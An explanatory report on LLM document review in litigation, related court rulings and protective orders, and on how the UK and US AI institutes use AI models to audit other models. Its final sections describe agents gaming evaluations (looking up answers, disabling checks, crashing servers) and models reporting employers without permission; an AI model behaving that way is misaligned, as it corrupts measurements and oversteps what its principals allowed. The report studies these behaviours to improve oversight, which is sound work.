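When a sample contains no relevant documents, statisticians use the "rule of three", which puts the elusion rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, where *n* is the number of documents sampled. Finding no relevant documents in a sample of 300 therefore suggests a rate below 1%. In a pile of 800,000, that could still mean almost 8,000 missed documents.

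### How software compares with human reviewers

In 2011, Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, published the founding comparison of technology-assisted review (TAR) with manual review. They used results from the TREC Legal Track, a public evaluation in which research teams and companies searched the same collection of documents. On five search tasks, they compared two teams that used TAR with people who had read and labelled documents without it.

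The TAR teams had an average recall of 77%, against 59% for the human reviewers. The difference in precision was much larger, 85% against 32%. Depending on the task, the human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack had picked two of the most successful teams, so their results show what TAR can achieve when skilled people use it, not what an average law firm would get.

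The study made it hard to argue that software must match a perfect human review, because human reviews are far from perfect. It also raised a problem for every later test, because researchers have to compare the software's labels with the judgement of people who make mistakes too.

Relativity and the firm Redgrave Data ran an early test of LLMs, described in *Beyond the Bar* (Omrani et al., 2024). They gave GPT-4 models the kind of instructions that human reviewers receive and used them in a live legal matter. The models reached 96% recall and 60% precision, while the human reviewers' recall was about 55%.

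### The 2026 tests of Relativity aiR

*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) tested aiR for Review, Relativity's LLM review tool, on documents from a closed case in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. The researchers work at Redgrave LLP, a law firm that specialises in electronic discovery, and an e-discovery vendor helped them select the sample.

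They excluded about 6% of the documents, which had too little text for the tool, or too much. They then refined the instructions on two sets of 50 documents, because the tool was treating certain industry terms as signs of relevance when they were not. The final run covered 1,600 emails and other staff documents and took about 35 minutes. Two lawyers who had led the original review divided the 1,600 documents between them and decided which ones were really relevant:

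| Label from aiR | Documents | Relevant according to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

If the company had handed over only the documents marked relevant, recall would have been 84% (469 of 559) and precision 85% (469 of 554). An earlier excerpt from the article gave recall as 89%, so older accounts of the study show slightly better results than the final version.

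Most of the missed documents were in the borderline group. If the company had handed over that group too, recall would have risen to 96%, but precision would have fallen to 58%. Having people read the 368 borderline documents might be better. If they judged them all correctly, recall would be 96% and precision about 86%.

The lawyers were told not to defer to the tool or to the earlier human labels, but this is weaker than a blind test, which would have hidden both from them. Only one lawyer judged each document, so the study cannot show how often the two lawyers would have disagreed.

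The tool did less well at sorting documents by issue. Its labels differed from the original reviewers' on at least one of ten issues in 380 of the 1,600 documents. The lawyers judged aiR fully right on 167 of these, the reviewers fully right on 126, and each partly right on the other 87.

One issue covered only documents from 2023. The tool found all 17 of them but also flagged 76 others, largely because it could not use the documents' dates. It also missed many spreadsheets and charts. A full test of the company's "workpapers", a type of document specific to its industry, was abandoned after a small sample. The tool could not detect which boxes were ticked on a checklist, and it processed each workpaper without the cover page that explained it.

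Emory (2025), in *Practical Testing for Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI Review*, similarly found that the same tool generally did well on issues that required close reading, but less well when a document had to meet several criteria or fall within certain dates.

Keeling and colleagues understood that aiR ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so today's models would probably do better on difficult text. But a better model would not help much if the software still did not give it the date, the cover page or the ticked boxes.

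### A test against a human team

In June 2026, Redgrave LLP published a second study, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was relevant only if it showed that someone had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so merely mentioning opioids or sales was not enough. One lawyer reviewed the collection using aiR, and a team of 24 people reviewed it using a continuous-learning classifier. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result.

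Keeling, in *Results Are In*, reports these figures:

| | aiR | Human team with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

Because the expert marked only 73 of the 1,000 documents as relevant, sampling error leaves a wide range for each recall estimate, about 78% to 94% for aiR and about 52% to 75% for the team. The ranges do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study tested only one human team, and a better one might have come closer to aiR's recall.

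Precision was much lower than in the subpoena study, partly because relevant documents were rarer. In that study, 35% of the sample was relevant, and aiR wrongly marked about 8% of the irrelevant documents as relevant. If only 7.3% of the documents had been relevant, as in the Mallinckrodt sample, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 45% instead of 85%. Precision on one collection therefore doesn't reliably predict precision on another.

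Keeling published his account on Relativity's own blog, and Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* promotes the study as independent. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes Cimplifi, which supported the work, as a neutral participant. The main published tests of aiR come from the company that sells it or from a firm that uses it in its practice. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but a test by a firm with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

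### How a standard check reported perfect recall

The Mallinckrodt study also cast doubt on the established methods. The human team checked its work in the usual way, by sampling documents it had set aside, and estimated that it had found 100% of the relevant material. The sample from the whole collection gave an estimate of 64%.

The legal technology analyst Neil Cameron explains the discrepancy in *Gen AI TAR*. When a reviewer wrongly marks a relevant document as irrelevant, the company doesn't hand it over, and the software trains on the wrong label. The usual check looks for relevant documents only among those the software ranked too low for anyone to read, so it cannot find one that a reviewer has already read and rejected.

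To avoid this problem, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend drawing one random sample at the end of the review from the entire collection, including everything people have rejected. The reviewers who check the sample should not know how anyone labelled the documents before. They can look at the disagreements afterwards, but should record every label they change.

The expert also changed some of his own labels. He looked again at 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and aiR had marked relevant, with the tool's reasons in front of him, and changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. By his later judgement, he had at first missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents, or 12%.

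Keeling sees this as evidence that aiR can help an expert notice things. Cameron replies that the tool may just have persuaded the expert, since no second expert checked the changes. No one tested whether aiR's reasons could also have led him to reject documents he had marked relevant. The study cannot settle who is right, but it shows that the "true" labels used to calculate recall can change.

### What recall and precision leave out

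Cameron had made a broader objection after a mock court hearing at Legalweek, a legal technology conference, in 2026. The former judge in the mock hearing ruled that recall and precision were enough to justify a review by an LLM. Cameron argues in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* that these figures measure whether the software retrieved the right documents, but not whether it interpreted them correctly.

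Suppose an LLM correctly marks an email about a chatbot's defect as relevant, but writes in its summary that engineers fixed the defect, when the email only proposes a fix. This error wouldn't change recall or precision. Neither would giving a bad reason for withholding a document as privileged, or leaving an important witness out of a timeline.

Cameron also objects that the same instructions can produce materially different results an hour later. The TREC Legal Track tested TAR independently, but he knows of no comparable test for LLM review. Grossman told Cameron's publication that the profession had started using these tools before anyone had independently validated them.

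Ahmadia and colleagues accept that LLM output varies between runs but describe the variation as minor. Developers can configure a model to give its most likely response every time, and they say such systems are more consistent than teams of human reviewers. They think whether a party measured its results matters more than which method it chose. They recommend testing again whenever the instructions, the model or the document collection changes substantially.

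Random sampling works well for sorting documents. Once a run is complete, every document has a label, and a sample measures the errors in those labels even if another run would have produced different ones. Variation between runs is a bigger problem when lawyers test the instructions on a sample and assume the full run will go equally well. They can deal with this by sampling again after the full run.

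By June, Cameron accepted that there was solid evidence LLMs could make yes-or-no decisions about relevance. But sampling for relevance does not address his objection about interpretation, which Ahmadia and colleagues partly share. They warn that an LLM's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached a label and may lead reviewers to trust it too much.

The problem is likely to grow, because lawyers increasingly use LLMs for more than sorting. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* predicted that by the end of 2026 lawyers would routinely use them to summarise documents, build timelines and prepare to question witnesses. The firm considers these uses arguably less risky because they don't determine which documents are handed over. But a lawyer who relies on a wrong summary may never open the document that would correct it.

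Lawyers could still take a random sample of summaries and compare each with its source. This would give them a rate of serious errors, but only if they could agree on what counts as serious. A timeline would be even harder to test, since two good lawyers might reasonably include different events.

### What other examiners can use

Any examiner who uses software to choose which items in a large set to review can estimate what it missed by checking a sample of the items it set aside, instead of rereading everything. For example, the financial authority whose LLM rates payment companies could check a sample of the companies the LLM cleared to look for any it cleared wrongly.

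Suppose the LLM clears 900 companies. The supervisors pick 60 of them at random, examine them closely and find three that break the rules. The elusion rate is 5%, which suggests that the LLM wrongly cleared about 45 companies. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 10 to 125, but the authority would know that the LLM had missed some violations and could decide whether to examine more companies. A government evaluator could likewise check a random sample of the records of a model's behaviour that its software has marked as harmless.

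The method works only if the people who read the sample can recognise what the software missed. If neither the LLM nor the supervisors notice a disguised breach, it won't be counted as an error. The method also can't rule out very rare events. An evaluator who reads 3,000 records and finds nothing dangerous can conclude that fewer than about one in 1,000 is dangerous, but a model that has millions of conversations could still have thousands of dangerous ones.

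A sample can reveal relevant documents that the software missed, but only among those that were collected. If a developer's engineers used a chat app to discuss a defect and nobody collected the messages, the software could find every relevant document it received and the court would still never learn about the conversation.

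## What courts ask of parties and judges who use AI

US judges agreed years ago that a party to a lawsuit may use software to sort its own files, but they still disagree about how much it must tell the other side about the results. The party can estimate what the software missed by sampling the discarded documents, but its opponent can't do the same without access to them. The extent of disclosure matters a great deal when the party is an AI developer.

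### From Da Silva Moore to Schulte v. LinkedIn

In 2012 Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first US opinion to approve technology-assisted review (TAR). The case, Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe, was a discrimination suit with about three million emails to search. As Peck recounts in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026), he accepted TAR for large cases if the lawyers followed a reasonable process, checked its quality and kept the effort in proportion to the case. The defendant had offered to show the plaintiffs the documents it used to train the software, and Peck wrote at the time that this openness made approval easier.

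In 2015, in Rio Tinto v. Vale, Judge Peck called it "black letter law" that courts let a party use technology-assisted review (TAR) if it wants to. But he noted that judges were split over how much the party must reveal if it does not volunteer the information (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, 2026). A year later, in Hyles v. City of New York, he refused to make the city use TAR, because the party that holds the documents normally chooses how to search them.

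Schulte v. LinkedIn extended this approach to LLMs in mid-2026. LinkedIn's Premium subscribers claim that the company monopolised professional networking and overcharged them. On 15 May LinkedIn gave them 25 search strings (combinations of keywords). It said it would run the strings first and then use Relativity aiR, the LLM review tool, on the resulting documents. That left 204,444 documents for aiR.

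According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the plaintiffs asked for details, and LinkedIn replied that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decision on each document's relevance, and that people would check samples from each category.

The plaintiffs objected to the keyword search, not to an LLM making these decisions. The search could remove relevant documents before aiR reviewed them, so the plaintiffs wanted aiR to review all the files of the 19 employees whose records LinkedIn was searching. They also wanted LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the tool. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all of these requests in an order signed on 30 June.

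Beeler applied the ordinary discovery test of whether a search is reasonable and proportionate to the case. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running aiR on everything would have meant paying to process several terabytes. The plaintiffs had not shown that any of the 25 search strings was too narrow. Beeler told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and let the plaintiffs return to court if the two sides could not agree.

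eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length Beeler's two reasons for denying the request for performance figures. First, LinkedIn had already complied with the court's order on electronic documents, which only required a party to say that it intended to use TAR. Second, the plaintiffs were asking for "discovery on discovery", meaning evidence about how LinkedIn searched rather than about the dispute itself. US courts usually allow this only if the party requesting it can point to a specific deficiency in what it received. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents in the review, and Beeler did not think that number alone proved anything.

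Her order does not bind other courts, but Peck describes it as the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance.

### What the ruling saves and what it hides

Beeler's approach keeps discovery costs down. A company that had to defend every setting of its software might go back to human review, which is slower and found fewer relevant documents in the published comparisons. The company also usually knows its own files best. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) treats that principle as central to the ruling. The company's lawyers must still certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, and a judge can punish them if they did not.

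But the plaintiffs couldn't see the figures most likely to reveal a failure until they had evidence of one. As ComplexDiscovery notes, only the company holds the data needed to measure elusion. Its opponent has to find gaps in other ways, such as noticing that half of an email conversation is missing or that a document from another lawsuit never turned up in this one.

Sharing the figures would probably have taken LinkedIn little extra work, because people were already checking samples. At 60 documents an hour, one person can read a fairly large sample of 2,400 discarded documents in about 40 hours. A better argument for keeping the figures secret is that each one could start another dispute about what counts as an error. A judge could limit these disputes by ordering one agreed set of figures at the end of the review.

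On 2 July, two days after Beeler signed her order, another judge in the same court gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) more than Beeler had allowed. The FTC was suing Uber, which was using an older TAR tool that learns from human labels. Uber had handed over about 18,000 documents and said it was a quarter finished, which implied a total of about 72,000. The FTC thought that was far too low, while Uber expected about 156,000 once it included Slack messages.

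Judge Thomas Hixson refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85% so close to the deadline, but he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had labelled irrelevant when they first trained the software. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), he reasoned that Uber's reviewers had found only about 10% of documents relevant, and that without data nobody could tell whether the search terms were too broad or the reviewers too strict. If the reviewers had been wrong about 5% of the documents they labelled irrelevant, the FTC could expect to find about 15 mistakes in the sample.

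An LLM like the one LinkedIn used has no training labels to sample. The nearest equivalent would be its written instructions and a sample of the documents it rejected. Berman and colleagues think it is unsettled whether a court would order a party to reveal the instructions, because lawyers write them and US law generally protects "work product", the material lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. It is also unclear whether courts could demand the reasons aiR gives for each decision.

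English judges have been more cautious about removing people from the process. In December 2025, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor banned AI-assisted review in Gormsen v. Meta. ComplexDiscovery, citing the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the tribunal did not consider the technology experimental or generally inappropriate when it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks. But the tribunal doubted that LLM tools could handle such a complex case.

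### When the defendant is an AI developer

Plaintiffs suing AI developers have sometimes obtained more than those in Schulte, mainly because the court settled the rules earlier. In the 2024 case Tremblay v. OpenAI, the judge ordered each side to disclose its search terms and, on request, its "end-to-end recall". He refused to let the plaintiffs help choose the search terms because he expected endless arguments over them, according to the law firm Sidley.

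The artists suing Stability AI and other companies over an image generator obtained a similar rule in March 2025. *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, also requires the parties to agree on separate terms before anyone uses technology-assisted review (TAR), or to take the disagreement to the court.

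End-to-end recall is the share of all relevant documents in the collection that the whole process finds. Suppose keywords find 80% of the relevant documents, and an LLM then finds 90% of those. The LLM's recall is 90%, but end-to-end recall is 72%. A sample of the documents that the LLM discarded would not include any of the 20% that the keywords missed.

The most detailed terms so far come from James v. Cerebras, a suit against an AI chipmaker over copyrighted works and AI training. The parties agreed to disclose which model they use, where it runs, which files it cannot read and every instruction they give it. They must report any change to the instructions within three business days. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the parties expect an elusion rate, the share of documents set aside as irrelevant that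 are in fact relevant, of no more than 3%.

That limit is less strict than it looks, because an LLM can have a low elusion rate and still have poor recall. An LLM that correctly marked 6,000 documents as relevant and discarded 200,000 could meet the limit even if it missed half of the relevant documents. The duty to disclose the instructions may therefore protect the plaintiffs better than the limit on errors.

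ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) advises lawyers to ask for such terms at the start of a case, because Schulte shows how hard it is to get them later. The advice is good, but a developer has little reason to agree unless it wants something in return or expects the judge to impose the terms anyway.

The developer usually runs the document review, may own better models than any the plaintiffs can buy, and knows its engineers' code names and jargon. Even with a better model, the instructions still need to be checked. Suppose 10,000 documents discuss a chatbot's defect, but the developer's lawyers tell the LLM to count as relevant only those in which an engineer confirmed it. If 4,000 documents meet this definition and the LLM finds 3,800 of them, the developer can truthfully report 95% recall, but the plaintiffs would receive only 38% of the documents they consider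 relevant. They could discover this from the instructions or from a random sample of rejected documents, but not from the recall figure.

### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted records of real ChatGPT conversations to find out how often it reproduces their articles. OpenAI, which had tens of billions of these records, offered to search a sample of 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

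Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this offer and ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million logs after removing details that could identify users. She found that the smaller number of logs, the removal of those details and a confidentiality order gave users enough protection. OpenAI argued that its own proposal would intrude less on users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

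She had also found that conversations with none of the plaintiffs' content could matter, as Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and those conversations could show what people normally use ChatGPT for.

The full sample of 20 million conversations also lets the plaintiffs estimate how often conversations reproduce passages from the publishers' articles. If 2,000 of them did, the rate would be one in 10,000, and if the sample is representative, 20 billion conversations would contain about two million such cases. If OpenAI had handed over only those 2,000, the plaintiffs would have had to trust that its search had found them all. A search for exact phrases, for instance, would have missed close paraphrases.

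In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 78 million and 10 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. Later logs could make the earlier copying look rarer than it was.

The same order shows other ways to close the gap. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, Wang found that the employee OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf was not properly prepared, and that a pattern of objections and his resulting answers "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She also granted the plaintiffs' request for the journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which they knew about from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

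In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their work (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If the accusation about the tools is true, OpenAI could have answered some of the central questions in the case long before the plaintiffs could. In early November the publishers were still waiting to hear whether the judge would decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

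After a long legal fight, the publishers obtained access that few outsiders have had. They then had to make sense of the logs. One person reading 60 conversations an hour would need about 160 years of full-time work to read the first 20 million, so a plaintiff in this position has to use software.

### Limits on putting evidence into AI services

A plaintiff may not be free to upload such material to an AI service. Courts often issue protective orders, which restrict what each side may do with the other's confidential documents, and recent ones mention AI. Kilpatrick's *Protective Orders in the Age of Generative AI* describes several versions:

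- In Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council (2025), a Minnesota court banned the parties from uploading confidential data to any generative AI platform.
- In United States v. Jackson (2025), a court in Washington state banned AI tools if anyone who had not agreed to follow the protective order would keep rights to the data.
- In Morgan v. V2X (March 2026), a Colorado court allowed an AI service only if its contract forbids the provider to train on the material or pass it on unnecessarily, and lets the user have it deleted. The user must keep written proof of these terms.
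- In Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals (March 2026), a Kansas court banned public AI tools for everything the parties exchange, including documents that are not confidential. More secure tools remain available, under conditions.

The judges in Morgan and Jeffries worried that a provider might keep the material or train a model on it, and that nobody could then get it back. The Kansas court also feared that companies would hand over less if their opponents could put everything into a public chatbot, according to Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* (2026).

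These orders mostly affect people with little money. The Colorado judge acknowledged that his terms rule out most free and cheap services, including the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The plaintiff in that case had no lawyer. A large law firm can buy a service whose contract meets the court's terms, but someone representing themselves may have to read a developer's confidential files without AI.

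A plaintiff with suitable computers could instead run an open-weight model locally, so that no AI company receives the documents. This would address the main concern in Morgan, but the Minnesota ban is broad enough that a careful lawyer would ask the judge first. A local model may also be weaker than the one the developer uses to defend itself.

Source code is even harder to analyze with AI, because courts often let the other side inspect it only on a secured computer with no internet connection, which rules out online AI services. In the Stability AI case, the judge chose a definition of source code that can include engineers' comments, formulas and technical specifications if revealing them would risk serious harm. Plaintiffs who want to use AI on this material should therefore ask early for permission to install a model on the inspection computer.

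A hosted model raises another problem when its maker is the defendant. According to Relativity's documentation, aiR is built on OpenAI models that run on Microsoft's cloud, so a plaintiff who used it against OpenAI would be reviewing OpenAI's files with OpenAI's technology. The documentation also states that the service retains no document data and that no one trains models on it. A plaintiff would want those promises in the contract and might still prefer another supplier.

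A party's conversations with an AI tool may also become evidence. In United States v. Heppner, a New York court held in February 2026 that a defendant's chats with a public AI service were not confidential communications with a lawyer. In Warner v. Gilbarco, a Michigan court protected similar material because the plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had used AI to prepare her case. Higher courts have not settled the matter, so asking a chatbot about the weak points of a lawsuit carries some risk.

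### When judges use AI

Some judges now use AI in their work. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit included invented quotations from earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order named people who had no part in the case and misquoted the state law at issue.

Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy, and a clerk of Wingate's had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both offices issued the drafts before the usual checks.

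The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025. It advises judges and their staff not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding a case, to AI. It also advises them to check everything an AI tool produces and consider whether to disclose that they used one. Individual courts can set their own rules.

Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, describes AI as potentially useful for summarising text and administrative work, but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. Judges must not enter private information into a public chatbot, and they remain personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name.

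Christopher McNall, a British tax tribunal judge, disclosed in his decision in VP Evans v. HMRC (2025) that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the documents and had checked that the summaries were accurate. He had not used it for legal research. The parties could therefore compare his account of the documents with the originals.

The known American errors were fairly easy to catch because a lawyer can look up a quotation in minutes, but an error in a technical explanation could be much harder to find. For example, a judge might privately ask a chatbot whether a developer could have removed a book from a trained model, and the chatbot might wrongly answer that this is simple. If the ruling never mentioned the conversation, neither side's expert could correct the mistake.

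US judicial ethics rules generally forbid judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own. Asking an AI tool to explain a passage in an expert's report is probably closer to using a dictionary than to investigating, but asking it which expert is right goes much further, especially if one of the parties made the tool. A judge who wants this kind of help could show both sides the question and the AI's answer and let them respond.

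### Proposed Rule 707

A party may also offer an AI system's output as evidence. The publishers suing OpenAI, for example, could have an LLM classify 20 million conversations and present the number that copied their articles. If an expert witness presents the result, the judge must apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the party to show that the testimony would help the court, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably.

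But a party might avoid these questions by offering the output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would prevent this by applying the same standards to machine-generated evidence, except the output of simple scientific instruments. In its draft explanation, the committee tells judges to consider whether the training data represents the people or situations in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions. For the chat logs, that would mean showing how often the LLM wrongly labelled a conversation as copied and how often it missed copying.

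The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. Some critics say it is unnecessary because Rule 702 already covers the problem. Others fear it would encourage parties to present AI output without an expert the other side can question. The rule could not take effect before December 2027, because the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court would first have to approve it and Congress would have time to block it.

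Even then, it would cover only evidence that a party offers to the court. It would not require LinkedIn to disclose how well aiR sorted its documents, or apply to a judge who uses a chatbot in private.

### Court-appointed experts

Judges could get independent technical help long before LLMs. Under Rule 706, a US federal judge can appoint an expert, whom the parties pay in most civil cases. The expert must share any findings with both sides, and either side can question the expert under oath. This gives the parties a chance to expose mistakes, which they would not have if the judge consulted a chatbot alone.

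In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed a panel of four scientists. They reported in late 1998 that the evidence did not show that the implants caused the diseases at issue. Their work helped courts with a question on which each side had its own paid experts, but it took about two years.

Judges rarely use this power. In a Federal Judicial Center survey of federal trial judges published in 1993, only about one in five had ever appointed an expert, and most of those had done so only once. Many judges prefer to leave the evidence to the parties, and they may not realise they need help until late in a case. They also worry that a jury will believe whomever the court chose.

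Panels of the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal usually have three members, often including an economist or another specialist who is not a judge. The specialist's expertise helps with questions about markets, but a panel chosen for a competition case may still know little about how an LLM works.

In AI cases, the hardest part of appointing an expert may be finding one who is independent. Many people who understand frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one, or depend on one for research funding or access. A judge could ask candidates to disclose these ties, much as the European Commission considers them before it appoints outside evaluators. The appointed expert could then use AI tools to search code or classify logs, and both sides could question the expert about the tools' errors.

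## How government evaluators use AI models to test other models

Courts mostly have to work with records that a developer already holds, but government evaluators can create their own by giving a model tasks and recording what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models this way, and now use other AI models to run some of the tests and read the results.

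### More transcripts than staff can read

An evaluator who asks a chatbot 200 questions can read all the answers. But an agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one task. The full record of the test, called a transcript, contains the agent's instructions and messages, every use of a tool and what the tool returned.

In one exercise, AISI gave 71 hacking challenges to agents built on nine models. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, according to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. If a third were that long and each took eight hours to read, reading those alone would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

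The pass rate, the share of attempts in which an agent solved the task, doesn't show why the other attempts failed, so evaluators also need the transcripts. One agent in the AISI exercise refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse filter in 30%. These attempts counted as failures even though the models may have had the necessary skill, so a dangerous model could look harmless.

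A pass rate can also be too high if agents find ways to cheat. Reading a few transcripts may not reveal the cheating. If agents cheat in one attempt out of 300, a random sample of 100 transcripts will contain no cheating about 72% of the time.

Both institutes run tests with Inspect, a software framework that AISI built. AISI had made it open source by 2024, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Inspect stores transcripts in a standard format, which makes it easier to search thousands of them with other software.

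### How Petri runs a test

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated testing, in October 2025. It uses three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor questions it, and the judge scores the result. A test works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", usually a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for.
2. The auditor plans the test. It writes the target's standing instructions and invents tools for it, such as an email account.
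3. The auditor plays the user and sends the target a message. If the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, for example the text of an email.
4. The auditor reads each response and decides what to do next. If the target refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception or flattery.
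6. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

To test whether a model would report its employer's wrongdoing without permission, an auditor model can invent a company, ask the target model to summarise documents for a meeting, and hide evidence of a crime among them. Anthropic found that several models tried to report such companies, especially when their instructions gave them a lot of freedom. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

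A researcher can set up a test like this in minutes, without building a fake company by hand. Anthropic's first trial used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. The current version, which Meridian Labs now develops with AISI's Red Team, has more than 170. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, by default each conversation can last up to 30 turns and the judge scores 38 kinds of behaviour from 1 to 10, citing the messages that support each score. A full run usually takes a few hours.

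A high average score for deception doesn't show how often a model deceives its users, because the average depends on how many of the test scenarios give the model a reason to deceive. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore advises using the scores mainly to compare models. In the first trial, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. But Sonnet often speculated about whether it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledged complicated the comparison.

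In the 2026 version, Anthropic ran 181 scenarios with two auditors and had judges from three companies score every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per target. The result therefore depends less on one model's quirks, though all the auditors and judges could still miss the same thing.

### How CAISI searched its tests for cheating

CAISI already had a large archive of transcripts and wanted to know whether the agents in them had cheated. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define cheating as exploiting a gap between what an evaluator wants a task to measure and how the task works. For example, an agent might find the answer online, or satisfy the automatic scoring program without solving the problem. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

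CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how the search worked:

1. The software gives a reviewer model the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. It also provides a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what to count and what to ignore.
2. The reviewer reports any cheating, with its reasons, the numbers of the relevant messages and a confidence from 1 to 10. It also notes whether the cheating led to a successful solution.
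3. Two other models review the same transcript independently.
4. The software averages the three results and keeps detections with an average confidence of at least 5. Confidences of 8, 6 and 2 would be enough, but 8, 3 and 2 would not.

People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported:

| Test | Task | How agents cheated | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string in a hacking challenge | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
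| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real software bug | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real software bug | Disabled a check, or wrote code that only suited the scoring tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Attack a server through a particular flaw | Overwhelmed the server instead | 4.8% |

On the first two tests, successful cheating was too rare to change the overall results much. The CVE-Bench figure is more serious. If a model passed 20% of its attempts and cheated successfully in 4.8%, its real pass rate would be about 15%, and nearly a quarter of its passes would have come from cheating.

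Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models in one comparison had tried to guess a secret string in Cybench without solving the challenge, some of them in most of their attempts, but every guess was wrong.

CAISI used the findings to repair its tests. It took its coding tests offline, limited internet access in its hacking tests to software installation and approved sites, and rewrote unclear rules. On CVE-Bench, for example, it had never told agents that they must use the specified flaw, so a model that crashed the server another way might have had no indication that this was forbidden.

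### How reliable the reviewers are

CAISI's first AI reviewers struggled to tell whether an agent had solved its task, and flagged many legitimate solutions as cheating. They became significantly more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Clearer task rules also helped. CAISI had started with overzealous reviewers so that they would miss fewer cases of cheating.

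Checking the flagged cases reveals false positives but not missed cases, so CAISI presents its percentages as lower bounds. Randomly sampling the unflagged transcripts, as lawyers do with discarded documents, would not help much because cheating is so rare. At a rate of 0.3%, 1,000 transcripts would contain only about three cases.

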